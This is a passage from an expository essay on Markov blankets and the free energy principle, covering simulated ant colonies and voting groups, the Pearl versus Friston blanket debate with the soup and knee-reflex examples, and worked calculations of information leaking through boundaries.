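Ant colonies are a good example because biologists often compare them to single organisms. In *Active Inferants*, Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues (2021) simulated colonies of 10 to 70 ants looking for food in a T-shaped maze. Each ant could detect the strength of a scent trail only in its own square and the eight around it, and preferred to move where the scent was strongest. Ants laid the scent only on their way home from the food. The food moved to the other arm of the maze every 500 steps, and the old trail slowly faded.

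The colonies found the food, and found it again after it moved, although no ant had a map of the maze. Friedman and colleagues specify that the decision process in their model belongs to a single ant, "not the colony as an entity", so the model does not show that the colony knew where the food was. The colony appears only in summary measurements, such as the number of round trips to the food. They also say that they use active inference as a statistical tool, not as an account of what real ants are doing.

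Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, took the other approach and built a group that counts as an agent in its own right. The group repeatedly chooses between three slot machines. One gives the preferred outcome 80% of the time and the other two give it 20% of the time. A sensory member sees each outcome and passes it unchanged to the internal members. Each internal member (there are 4, 8, 16 or 100) chooses a machine by active inference, planning two plays ahead. An active member treats these choices as votes and picks a machine at random, with each machine's probability equal to its share of the votes. The sensory and active members are the group's blanket.

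Waade and colleagues then treated the group as a single subject and estimated its precision using only what it observed and what it did. Precision measures how consistently an agent picks the option it judges best. They compared the group's precision with that of its internal members.

When the members were identical, the group had the same precision as they did. When their precision varied, the group's roughly followed the average. But when the active member always chose the machine with the most votes, the group became much more precise than its members. To see why, suppose 101 people each independently pick the better of two machines 60% of the time. A group that follows one randomly chosen vote will also pick it 60% of the time, while a group that follows the majority will pick it about 98% of the time. When members preferred different outcomes, however, their votes conflicted and the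 group looked much less precise than a typical member.

So a group's properties as an agent can differ from those of its members and can depend on how it combines their choices. The group-level description is therefore informative, because describing a typical member wouldn't give the same result. Waade and colleagues put the members into a blanket structure by hand instead of deriving it from conditions like those in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, so the experiment doesn't show that groups form blankets. They also chose the type of model to fit to the group, and they point out that a real group might not have a suitable model of its environment.

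Other authors go further with less evidence. *The nature of beliefs and believing* extends the idea to communities, whose members can predict the world better by pooling what they know, and describes these communities as agents made up of other agents. Palacios and colleagues, whose simulations cover two levels, suggest that the same mechanics might apply from the quantum scale through cells and species "all the way up to a cosmological scale", though they admit this may sound fanciful.

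### Does "adaptive" active inference narrow the field?

Kirchhoff and colleagues knew that a definition this broad might explain nothing, so they distinguished the "mere" active inference of the two pendulum clocks from the "adaptive" active inference of living things. The clocks synchronize only while the beam is free to move, and neither clock can do anything to change its situation.

Kirchhoff and colleagues explain what the clocks lack by imagining pendulums that can jump from beam to beam. An adaptive pendulum would look for a beam whose small movements revealed that other pendulums were hanging from it. It would need a model of what it would sense on each beam, and it would choose the beam with the lowest expected free energy, which is the free energy it predicts would result from that choice. An animal is adaptive in the same way when it avoids a riverbank because it predicts what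 would happen if it fell in.

We can apply this test to the systems described so far by asking what determines their behaviour.

| System | What determines its behaviour | Kind of active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Two clocks on a beam | Present forces | Mere |
| Cells and ensembles simulated by Palacios and colleagues | Present mismatch between expected and detected signals | Mere |
| One ant simulated by Friedman and colleagues | Predicted results one step ahead | Adaptive |
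| The ant colony | Its ants' choices, with no model at the colony level | Unclear |
| One internal member of the group built by Waade and colleagues | Predicted results two plays ahead | Adaptive |
| The group | A vote, which a model that plans two plays ahead can describe | Adaptive only if a good description is enough |

The test excludes the clocks, as intended, but it also excludes every cell and ensemble in the simulations by Palacios and colleagues, because these respond to present mismatches without comparing possible futures. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that nested living systems assemble through adaptive active inference, but the simulation meant to support this claim uses only mere active inference.

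The test is less useful for choosing between levels, because it is applied to one system at a time and any number of systems can pass. If a good description is enough to pass, both the group and its internal members are adaptive. Kirchhoff and colleagues also believe that all living systems can predict the results of their actions, so an animal's cells pass along with the animal. They wouldn't consider this a failure, since they wanted to exclude clocks and keep the nesting. One could try to rank the systems that pass by how far ahead they plan, but this would be an additional rule.

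It is also unclear how demanding the test is. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, give the example of a bacterium that swims in a straight line and becomes more likely to turn in a random direction when conditions get worse. This could be a simple reaction, but they argue that a model of the environment can be implicit in an organism's behaviour even if no separate part of the organism represents the future. Bacteria pass the test easily if an implicit model is enough, but many cells may fail if the organism has to compare predicted outcomes.

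Kirchhoff himself later found the distinction insufficient. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) start from the problem that a pebble has a blanket too. Its surface responds to pressure and temperature, and the pebble releases heat into its surroundings. They argue that measuring complexity doesn't solve the problem, because a whole shingle beach can count as an ensemble of pebbles with its own blanket. As the beach gets larger and more varied, its internal states might become as complex as those of a bacterium.

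They therefore treat the ability to adjust to the environment as only one feature of autonomy, and define autonomy by two other properties. The first is operational closure, meaning the system's processes form a network in which each helps sustain another and is sustained by another. The second is precariousness, meaning these processes would stop without that support. In a cell, metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange supplies the metabolism. A pebble has no such loop. The river moves the pebble and the movement wears it down, but the wear does nothing to keep the river flowing. *A Matter of Time* takes a similar position, basing agency on a system's organisation and denying that a blanket makes anything alive, autonomous or an agent.

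This is a better way to exclude pebbles and beaches, because it depends on a difference in kind rather than a threshold of complexity. But it doesn't pick out a single level either. Van Es and Kirchhoff mention that a cell's metabolism contains a closed loop, in which enzymes help make the enzymes that make them. The whole cell is a larger loop around it.

### Does a larger boundary mean larger goals?

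In Pezzulo and Levin's 2026 version of the nested view, each cell has a blanket, the cells together form an organism with a larger blanket, and social groups or colonies could have larger ones still. The cells keep goals of their own, but the organism coordinates and constrains them.

They also add a way to compare levels by the size of their goals. A system's "cognitive light cone" is the extent, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. A bacterium keeps track of the sugar around it, while a person can work to stabilise food prices over the next century. A goal here can be as simple as a state the system returns to after a disturbance. Single cells maintain their own chemistry over microns and minutes. By sharing electrical signals, the cells of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, can together store the pattern of a whole limb and rebuild the limb after an injury. On this view,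 the limb is a goal of the collective and not of any one cell.

Pezzulo and Levin link this to blankets by saying that the boundary provides "a statistical measure of the scale of its Self". If that were right, a larger blanket would mark an agent with larger goals.

In ordinary space, a larger boundary doesn't necessarily mean larger goals. The shingle beach has a much larger blanket than a crab that lives on it, but it has no larger goals. Someone who goes from baking a cake to planning food policy for the next century has larger goals, but their body's boundary stays the same. Pezzulo and Levin could reply that they mean a boundary in a "problem space", the range of conditions that an agent tries to control. But we would first have to know what the agent is trying to control to draw that boundary, so its size couldn't serve as independent evidence of the agent's goals.

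They interpret cancer as a breakdown in coordination across the organism, in which the affected cells go on pursuing local goals. The physical parts are much the same, but the scale at which they work together has changed. They also warn that nesting doesn't necessarily lead to wider agency, and call it "only one possible statistical description" of how the levels of a living system depend on each other.

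## Is a blanket found in the world or drawn by the modeller?

Most of the boundaries described so far depended on a modeller's choice. Friston and colleagues chose how many internal states each particle of brain should have, and Palacios and colleagues specified which signals their simulated cells expected. A blanket might therefore reflect the model more than the organism. Bruineberg and colleagues develop this worry in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 35 commentaries and a reply.

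### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the term "Markov blanket" now covers two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model, the set of variables someone needs to know to estimate another variable. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a feature of the world, the actual boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

They explain the difference with a map. A river on a map stands for something in the landscape, while a contour line is not physically there on the hillside. In their view, Markov blankets were originally something like contour lines, but free-energy theorists have come to treat them as things in the world, like rivers.

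One of their examples is *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, a 2018 paper by Micah Allen and Friston. Allen and Friston first write that the boundary of a living system "can be described as" a Markov blanket, which could just mean that the description is useful. On the next page they write that a system exists only as long as it conserves its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which makes the blanket something an organism has to keep intact. Other papers describe blankets as "inducing" independence between inside and outside. In Pearl's alarm network, John's call and Mary's call are independent given the alarm because each neighbour responds only to the alarm. "Blanket" is a name for that pattern, so the blanket doesn't induce the independence.

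Bruineberg and colleagues allow that a blanket could match a real boundary, but they deny that the mathematics alone can establish the match. Getting from "these variables are independent given those" to "the organism ends here" requires further premises, for example that the model's variables correspond to the organism's parts and that screening off is what makes something a boundary. They suspect that philosophical arguments that rely on blankets, including arguments about whether the mind extends beyond the body, depend mainly on these premises.

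### How a blanket appears in the primordial soup

They trace the change in meaning largely to the simulation in Friston's 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*. Friston wanted to show how something like a cell could form in a "primordial soup".

The simulated soup is made of particles moving through a thick fluid. Each particle has a position and an electrochemical state. The particles affect one another only at short range, through Newtonian forces, which change how they move, and through electrochemical forces. Friston prevents a third of the particles from exerting any electrochemical force on the others. As the simulation runs, the particles gather into a blob.

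Friston then stops the simulation and records the couplings in a matrix. An entry is 1 if one particle affects another electrochemically, and 0 otherwise. Each 1 becomes an arrow in a network. Friston then uses a method from spectral graph theory, which analyses networks through their matrices, to find the eight most densely coupled particles, and designates these as the internal states.

Pearl's rule then gives the blanket of the eight particles, and the remaining particles are external. Blanket particles with external parents are sensory, and the rest are active. If we colour the particles by role, the blanket forms a ring around the internal particles, much like a cell membrane.

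Nobody drew the ring by hand, so it looks like a discovery. But Friston had to settle several things before it could appear.

| Decision | What Friston used | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Which influences count as links | Electrochemical forces alone | Newtonian forces as well |
| How strong an influence must be | One cut-off | A higher or lower cut-off |
| When to record the couplings | The end of the run, treated as a steady state | An earlier or later time |
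| Which particles are internal | The most densely coupled ones | Any other set |
| How many are internal | Eight | More or fewer |

Bruineberg and colleagues find it unclear why the matrix leaves out the Newtonian forces. The omission can change the boundary. A particle that pushes an internal particle without affecting it electrochemically may count as external, but it would be in the blanket if pushes counted as links.

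The choice of internal particles matters even more, because we have to make it before we can apply Pearl's rule. Picking the most densely coupled set is sensible if we are looking for something like a cell, but the definition of a blanket does not require it.

The ring is also weak evidence that the eight particles are special. The forces act only at short range, so a particle's parents and children are always nearby. Any compact cluster Friston chose in the middle of the blob would therefore probably have a similar ring around it, and the ring's location would depend on his choice.

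Friston and colleagues accept much of this. In their brain study, they write that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition", meaning a unique division into particles. They add that starting from different internal states would give a different result.

The matrix also doesn't guarantee a blanket, because Pearl's rule is for networks without loops, and particles in the soup can affect each other in both directions. Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley point this out in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, one of the commentaries. In a system with loops, activity circulates, and the inside and outside can remain correlated given the blanket even if no arrow joins them directly.

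Even if the blanket holds in the simulation, it might not hold in a real soup. Bruineberg and colleagues compare the simulation to the Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off according to fixed rules. Researchers use the game to study how self-maintaining patterns could arise, but they don't claim that real organisms follow its rules. Bruineberg and colleagues don't object to Friston's simulated soup if people treat it the same way.

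### The doctor's hammer

Another of their examples uses a network with no loops, so Pearl's rule clearly applies, but it still gives a strange boundary. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, by sending a motor command from the brain to the same neurons. Finally, another person could move the leg by kicking it. The network has seven variables:

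- doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → leg movement
- patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons
- other person's kick → leg movement

Suppose the motor command is the internal state. Its blanket then consists of its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the activity of the spinal neurons) and that child's other parent (the hammer). In Friston's scheme, the hammer is a sensory state because its own parent, the doctor's intention, is external. A particle in Friston's sense includes its blanket, so the hammer is part of the patient.

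A tap of the hammer can explain away the firing of the neurons, so the hammer is in this blanket, just as the earthquake was in the blanket of burglary. We need to know about the hammer to estimate the motor command, but that is no reason to count it as part of the patient's senses.

The hammer stays in the blanket even if we choose the spinal neurons as the inside instead of the motor command. The blanket is then {motor command, hammer, leg movement, other person's kick}. The hammer is now included as a parent, and the other person's kick is a new member.

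Larger insides don't help either. Four of the variables belong to the patient: the intention, the motor command, the spinal neurons and the leg movement. They can form 15 insides, and the hammer is in the blanket of all 12 that include the motor command or the spinal neurons. If all four are inside, the blanket is just the hammer and the other person's kick.

### Finer and coarser models

The natural reply is that the network is too crude because it leaves out the steps between the hammer and the spinal cord. The hammer stretches a tendon and muscle, and a sensory nerve carries a signal from there to the spinal cord. Bruineberg and colleagues anticipate this reply, and in their response to the commentaries they accept that a different set-up, suggested by Rainer Spiegel, describes the reflex better. We can see what a change of detail does by working out the blanket of the motor command for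 several versions of the network.

| Variables in the model | Blanket of the motor command |
|---|---|
| The original seven without the spinal neurons | Patient's intention, leg movement, hammer, other person's kick |
| The original seven | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| The original seven and the sensory nerve signal | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, sensory nerve signal |
| All of these and the signal travelling down the spinal cord | Patient's intention, signal in the spinal cord |

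If the modeller adds the sensory nerve signal, it replaces the hammer in the blanket, because the signal is now the spinal neurons' other parent. The boundary moves again if the modeller also adds the signal that travels down the spinal cord. That signal becomes the motor command's only child and has no other parent, so the blanket no longer includes anything on the hammer's side of the network.

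The finer models avoid the odd result about the hammer, but they don't place the boundary at the patient's skin. In *Of Bayes and bullets* (2017), quoted by Bruineberg and colleagues, Michael Anderson argues that if the boundary lies at the cause closest to the brain, we end up with "the chemicals at the nearest synapse, or the ions at the last gate". We can put the boundary at the skin by including a variable for the skin and leaving out the finer steps, but then we have chosen the model to fit the boundary.

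The usual way to choose between models is Bayesian model selection, which scores models higher for fitting the data and lower for complexity. Bruineberg and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't settle which model to use. First, it can only compare models of the data we have, so a brain scan that averages over many thousands of neurons can't support a model of individual ones. Second, it favours the simplest model that predicts well, which may leave out real parts of the system. For example, a model of a burglar alarm can leave out the wiring if it is only used to tell whether a house is being burgled, but an electrician needs a model that includes it.

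### One mathematical object or two?

In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) rejects the distinction between Pearl and Friston blankets. Ramstead, who co-wrote several of the papers that Bruineberg and colleagues criticise, argues that both are simply Markov blankets, one arising in static networks and the other in systems that change over time.

Ramstead compares this to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. No natural number lies between 1 and 2, but infinitely many real numbers do. The number 1 is the same object in both number systems, although its properties differ.

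The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Friston blankets have nothing to do with conditional independence. But it also supports the critics' main point. A proof that no natural number lies between 1 and 2 doesn't establish the same for real numbers. Similarly, a result about blankets in static networks might not hold for a living cell, so we would have to prove it again or add assumptions.

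*The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg and colleagues' reply to the commentaries, answers "a resounding no" to the question of whether Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same. Its best example is the present moment in a Markov process. The future depends on the past only through the present, so the present is a Markov blanket between them. Yet Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr have written that this is not the kind of blanket the free energy principle uses. Besides conditional independence, a Friston blanket requires a steady state and a particular pattern of missing couplings between internal, external, sensory and active states.

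This dispute matters less than its tone suggests, because even if Ramstead is right that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, anyone who applies the concept to an organism still has to show that the organism meets the further conditions.

### Useful fictions and real boundaries

Ramstead also argues that the free energy principle belongs to physics and makes no metaphysical claims. Ramstead defends instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are literally false but help us understand the world. On this view, a blanket is part of a scientist's model of an organism's boundary, and the scientist can test the model against data and improve it.

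In the commentary *Making reification concrete*, the philosopher Mel Andrews similarly argues that scientists can speak as if an organism were a network without believing it, just as children who pretend that sticks are guns still know that they are sticks. Bruineberg and colleagues agree that some researchers are this careful, but say others are not. They quote *Multiscale integration*, a paper with Ramstead as lead author, which states that its claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological". Ramstead replies that this kind of ontology only builds models of boundaries, and that they have misunderstood it.

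Instrumentalism avoids the charge of confusing a model with the system it describes. But it also means we can't use a blanket to settle where an agent really ends, because a model that puts the boundary somewhere else might be just as useful for another purpose.

Other defenders argue that the boundaries are real. In *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy". Someone can believe that blankets pick out real boundaries without believing that the world is made of blankets, just as someone can trust a map without believing that rivers are blue lines. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that some writers do seem to hold the literal view. They accept that a more moderate realism is possible, but say that it needs a "stable and non-arbitrary mapping" between the model and the organism. They argue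 that researchers have so far applied the formalism only to toy models that take such a mapping for granted.

Some realists try to narrow the candidates by counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. This doesn't exclude enough, because researchers have also described the Earth's climate and the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed, as minimising free energy.

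Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, argue that the instrumentalist and realist readings lie on a continuum. A scientist can start with a blanket as a convenient tool, then add detail about how the system works, such as the processes by which a cell produces its own boundary. As the model becomes more specific about causes, it becomes more reasonable to take it as a description of the system.

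This is a good account of how people can come to trust a model, and it doesn't require anyone to decide at the start whether the blanket is real. But the trust comes mostly from the added detail. Seth and colleagues reply that the blanket still helps to specify the parts of the model that deal with boundaries, which is useful but a smaller role than finding the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues like the idea of a spectrum but don't think that Pearl blankets belong at one end and Friston blankets at the other, since realists can use Pearl blankets and instrumentalists can use Friston blankets.

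The neuroscientist Jeff Beck offers a more practical defence in *Markov blankets and Bayesian territories*. Beck thinks that models are all we have, and that their purpose is to predict observations. If some observed quantities form a blanket around others, we can ignore what is inside and still predict what happens outside, as long as we keep observing the blanket. This is why physicists can often ignore what protons are made of. Beck's defence gives blankets a testable meaning without metaphysics, but it applies to every blanket in a system, so it doesn't identify which one belongs to an agent.

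Friston's position is unclear. Bruineberg and colleagues quote Friston (2022), *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, as answering that Pearl and Friston blankets are all just Markov blankets, that the free energy principle does use blankets in an ontological sense, and, on whether any blanket is privileged, that "there are many ways of carving nature at its joints". They see a tension between the first two answers, because they distinguished Pearl from Friston blankets to separate a technical use from an ontological one. The last answer is consistent with there being many real boundaries, none of them privileged.

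In their reply, Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that researchers can use active inference to model perception and planning, and judge the models by their results, without claiming that a blanket marks the edge of the organism.

### Model-dependent does not mean arbitrary

The soup and hammer examples show that where a blanket lies depends on the model. This doesn't make it arbitrary if we have good reasons for choosing that model, since a choice is arbitrary only when there is no better reason for it than for the alternatives. Once we have chosen the model, the facts can determine where the boundary lies.

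Contour lines are a good example of something partly chosen by the modeller and partly fixed by the world, even though Bruineberg and colleagues use them to illustrate things that exist only on the map. A mapmaker chooses whether to draw a line for every 10 metres of height or every 50, but the terrain determines where the 500-metre line goes, so a map can put it in the wrong place.

Blankets work in much the same way. In the chain of seven thermometers, we were free to choose {2, 3, 4} as the inside, but that choice fixed the boundary as {1, 5}. Measurements could show that {1, 6} is wrong, because thermometer 5 would still carry information about thermometer 4 once the readings of 1 and 6 were known.

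The different models of the knee reflex don't contradict each other. Each correctly describes the independences among its own variables, and averaging over the variables that a coarser model leaves out turns a finer model into the coarser one, so the models must be consistent. Experiments can also check the causal links between the variables. If a doctor numbs the sensory nerve, the hammer no longer makes the spinal neurons fire, and if the doctor stimulates the nerve electrically, the neurons can fire without the hammer. The nerve therefore lies between the hammer and the neurons, whatever anyone chooses to include in a model. But these experiments don't determine which link in the chain is the patient's boundary.

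Some choices are arbitrary, or close to it. Bruineberg and colleagues say this about the number of internal particles in the soup, for which they could find no clear reason. One way to test how much such a choice matters is to vary it. If the same boundary appears with six, eight or ten internal particles, and with several cut-offs for the links, it probably reflects something about the soup, whereas a boundary that moves every time mostly reflects the settings.

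A boundary that passes this check might still not be the only candidate. Bruineberg and colleagues mention that we could divide a cell into five arbitrary parts and, with suitable thresholds, find conditional independence around one of them as well as at the membrane. A biologist has good reasons to prefer the membrane, since it controls what enters and leaves the cell and the cell keeps rebuilding it. But an arbitrary part of the cell can have a blanket without either of these properties.

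## What happens when a boundary leaks, moves or is constantly rebuilt?

The cell membrane is the standard example of a Markov blanket, but a real cell carries its membrane along as it crawls and keeps replacing that membrane. Even a boundary that never moves can fail to be a Markov blanket, because its state at one moment may not capture everything the inside and outside have in common. Such a boundary leaks, meaning that someone who knows its state can still learn about one side by observing the other.

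Free-energy theorists have responded by changing the definition of a blanket. They first added the boundary's history to the definition, and some now let the boundary's parts change from moment to moment.

### A wall that leaks information

Suppose the outdoor temperature affects a wall's temperature, which affects the temperature of the room behind it, and nothing else links the room to the outdoors. The wall's temperature at a single moment is not a Markov blanket, even though the wall looks like an ideal one.

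Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the temperatures outdoors, in the wall and in the room, each expressed as a difference from its long-run average. To keep things simple, influence runs only inward. Over a short time $dt$, the temperatures change by

$$dx_1 = -x_1\,dt + \text{noise}, \qquad dx_2 = (x_1 - x_2)\,dt + \text{noise}, \qquad dx_3 = (x_2 - x_3)\,dt + \text{noise}.$$

The wall drifts towards the outdoor temperature, and the room drifts towards the wall's temperature. The three noise sources are independent, and each has a variance of 2 per unit of time.

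After a while the variances and covariances stop changing. In this steady state they satisfy an equation that Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) use in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*:

$$J\Sigma + \Sigma J^{\mathsf T} + 2\Gamma = 0.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, $J$ lists how strongly the variables push themselves and one another, and $2\Gamma$ contains the noise variances. For the wall, the solution is

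$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 & 1/4 \\ 1/2 & 3/2 & 7/8 \\ 1/4 & 7/8 & 15/8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formula from the thermometer chain then gives the covariance between the outdoors and the room that remains once we know the wall's present temperature:

$$\Sigma_{13 \mid 2} = \frac14 - \frac{\frac12 \times \frac78}{\frac32} = -\frac{1}{24}.$$

That is a partial correlation of about −0.04, meaning the correlation left after fixing the wall's temperature. It is negative because the room lags behind the wall. If it is warmer outdoors than you would expect from the wall's temperature, the wall has probably been warming up, and the room is still responding to the cooler wall of a little while ago.

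The leak disappears if we know the wall's whole history. The room's temperature is a weighted sum of the wall's past temperatures plus the room's own noise, which is independent of the outdoor temperature. (The weights fade quickly, so the wall's temperature five time units ago counts less than 1% as much as its temperature now.) The wall is therefore a path blanket but not a snapshot blanket.

With a partial correlation of −0.04, learning the outdoor temperature would reduce the remaining variance of the room's temperature by only about 0.15%. If each link had strength $c$ instead of 1, the leftover covariance would be $-c^4/(16 + 8c^2)$, or about −0.000006 when $c = 0.1$. But the leak can also be large. If the noise in the wall and the room had a hundredth of the variance, the partial correlation would be about −0.53, and the outdoor temperature would account for more than a quarter of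 the remaining variance. The wall would then have so little noise of its own that it would change almost entirely because of the outdoors, so the outdoor temperature would be a good guide to the wall's earlier temperature.

### What the critics proved

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, pointed out that papers on the principle define a blanket in two ways. Friston's 2013 paper required that the inside and the outside not affect each other directly. Later work required the two sides to be statistically independent given the boundary's present state, and claimed that this followed from the first definition. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither definition implies the other.

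The counterexamples from Biehl and colleagues have four variables, one each for the external, sensory, active and internal states. In the first, every influence that Friston's scheme allows has a strength of −2/3, so a rise in one variable pushes down the variables it affects. The forbidden influences are all zero. The partial correlation between the external and internal states, calculated from their matrix, is about 0.15, so the boundary leaks. The second example has allowed influences of −1/2 and adds forbidden ones of about −0.08. These cancel the leak exactly, so the system has a perfect snapshot blanket even though its inside and outside affect each other directly.

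Biehl and colleagues also found gaps in the step from blankets to inference. They constructed systems that meet both definitions but for which Friston's free energy equations have no solution in terms of beliefs that the internal states encode. In other cases a solution exists, but the belief can be arbitrarily far from the one Bayes' rule would give. Later versions of the theory avoid this by assigning beliefs to the most likely internal state for each state of the boundary. But that internal state depends only on the boundary, so Biehl and colleagues ask why we should say that the inside holds the belief. Their question makes it harder to use a blanket to show where an agent's mind is.

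Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the observations were correct but that "none confound the FEP". Biehl and colleagues had not claimed to refute the principle, and they left open whether someone could repair the argument.

Aguilera and colleagues asked how often snapshot blankets occur. They studied linear systems with weak links, which are about the simplest systems that can have a cycle of perception and action. To a first approximation, every system with the right pattern of influences has a blanket. The leak shows up in the next approximation. For one variable of each kind, the entry of the precision matrix that links the outside $y$ and the inside $x$ is roughly

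$$H_{yx} \approx -\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\left(C_{ys}C_{xs} + C_{ya}C_{xa}\right),$$

where $C_{ys}$ is the strength of the sensory state's influence on the outside, $C_{xs}$ is its influence on the inside, the other two terms are the same for the active state, and $\varsigma^2$ sets the amount of noise. The boundary leaks when one of its variables pushes on both sides.

For example, a wall with heating pipes inside it might separate two rooms. If the wall warms both rooms the way the first wall warmed one, the rooms' temperatures still have a partial correlation of 0.2 given the wall's present temperature, because both rooms are still warm from what the pipes were doing earlier.

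The leak vanishes if the terms in the formula cancel, or if the variables in each pair influence each other equally. When the noise is also equal throughout, these symmetric influences make the precision matrix proportional to the matrix of links, so a missing link gives a zero in the precision matrix. The boundaries of the thermometers on the rod could be exact because heat flows as easily from 3 to 4 as from 4 to 3. Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things, by contrast, depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings, such as those that regulate the flow of matter and energy across a membrane.

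The theory's derivation also assumes that certain circulating flows between the inside, the boundary and the outside are absent. Aguilera and colleagues found that this assumption requires even more symmetry. Biehl and colleagues proved a similar result for a version of the theory that rules out such flows. In that version, the sensory states can no longer directly influence the internal states, so the label "sensory" doesn't fit them well.

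Aguilera and colleagues raise another objection that also concerns history. The theory averages the direction in which a system moves over all the occasions when its boundary is in a given state, and treats that average as a guide to how the system behaves. They describe a system of two variables that spirals in towards a resting point, although the averages point away from it. Defenders say that the inference appears only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population maximises its fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one animal will do.

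All these results concern linear systems. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger and nonlinear links to worsen the problems, while defenders expect the problems to lessen in large nonlinear systems. Da Costa describes one version of the defenders' view, a partly proved conjecture that links path blankets to snapshot blankets.

### From snapshots to histories

In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that the calculations by Aguilera and colleagues were largely correct and that the snapshot version of the theory does not suit some simple systems. He conjectured that a version based on paths would restore the theory. On the critics' side, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) reached a compatible conclusion in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argued that we rarely have reason to expect independence given the boundary's present state, but that it holds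 given the boundary's history under mild assumptions.

A path blanket has the same formula as any other Markov blanket, but its terms stand for whole trajectories instead of single states. In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) give general equations meant to guarantee one. The inside and the outside must not influence each other directly, and their noise and the boundary's noise must be independent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* relies on the same conditions. These are slightly too weak because they let a single boundary variable respond to both sides, which allows explaining away. If a wall has been warming up and the room on its left turns out to be cold, the room on its right was probably hot, so each room is informative about the other once the wall's history is known.

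A boundary can be a perfect Markov blanket at each moment and still fail as a path blanket, which requires inside and outside to be independent given the boundary's history. Suppose the wall and each of the two rooms influence each other equally, with a strength of 0.5. The rooms' temperatures are then exactly independent given the wall's present temperature, but they have a partial correlation of about −0.05 given its history so far. Dividing the boundary into sensory and active states, as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa do, fixes this. If sensory states respond only to the outside and active states only to the inside, no part of the boundary responds to both, and the path blanket holds.

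Moving to paths also reduces the number of candidates. On the rod of seven thermometers, if each reading influences its neighbours, a path boundary has to be two thermometers thick. For example, the boundary of {1} becomes {2, 3}, because thermometer 2 responds to both 1 and 3. Of the 127 possible insides, 30 have a path boundary that leaves something outside, compared with 70 for snapshots. Those 30 still include nested insides, from {1} up to {1, 2, 3, 4}.

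The change has not reached everyone who uses the theory. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review, still uses the snapshot definition.

### How much leakage is too much?

One could also keep the snapshot definition and accept a small leak. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) responds this way to a paper by Raja and colleagues, who had argued that some interesting systems have no blanket. It describes "soft blankets", which need not seal off the inside completely, and a "blanket index", which is zero for a strict blanket and grows as the system gets closer to having everything linked to everything else. Under this looser definition, the chance of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows.

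If nearly every large system has soft blankets, that answers the objection that blankets are rare, but it also means that finding one is not much evidence of an agent. And since the index is a matter of degree, somebody has to decide how large it can get before the boundary no longer counts as a blanket.

This decision can move the boundary. Suppose the wall has two layers, and influence runs from the outdoors to the outer layer, then the inner layer, then the room. Each step follows the same rule and has the same noise as before. With the room as the inside, we can look for the smallest boundary that keeps the correlation between the room and everything outside it within some limit.

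| Largest correlation allowed | Boundary of the room | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None needed | Inner layer, outer layer, outdoors |
| 0.05 | Inner layer | Outer layer, outdoors |
| 0.02 | Both layers | Outdoors |
| 0.01 | Both layers and the outdoors | Nothing |

The room's boundary can have zero, one, two or three variables depending on the limit, even though the physics is the same. The strictest limit in the table leaves nothing outside, so the room has no boundary by the rule used for the thermometer chain.

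A purpose can justify tolerating a small correlation. Someone who wants to keep the room within a degree of its target can ignore a correlation of 0.04, so the inner layer is a good enough boundary for them. But that tolerance depends on their purpose, like the choice of variables in the knee reflex.

The amount of data can also act as a tolerance without anyone choosing it. In the original wall, distinguishing the leak from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 independent snapshots. A researcher with 200 snapshots would probably report a clean blanket, while one with 20,000 would report a leak.

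### When the parts keep changing

So far the boundary has consisted of the same variables throughout, but if we identify a living boundary with particular molecules, it doesn't stay the same for long. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, argues that organisms differ from machines because they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries.

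The commentary's main example is *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould that spends much of its life as single crawling cells. It cites a 1999 estimate by Aguado-Velasco and Bretscher that such a cell turns over its entire outer membrane in about 4 to 10 minutes. The cell pulls pieces of membrane inside and fuses other pieces back onto the surface. A blanket made of particular membrane molecules would therefore last only minutes, even though the cell survives.

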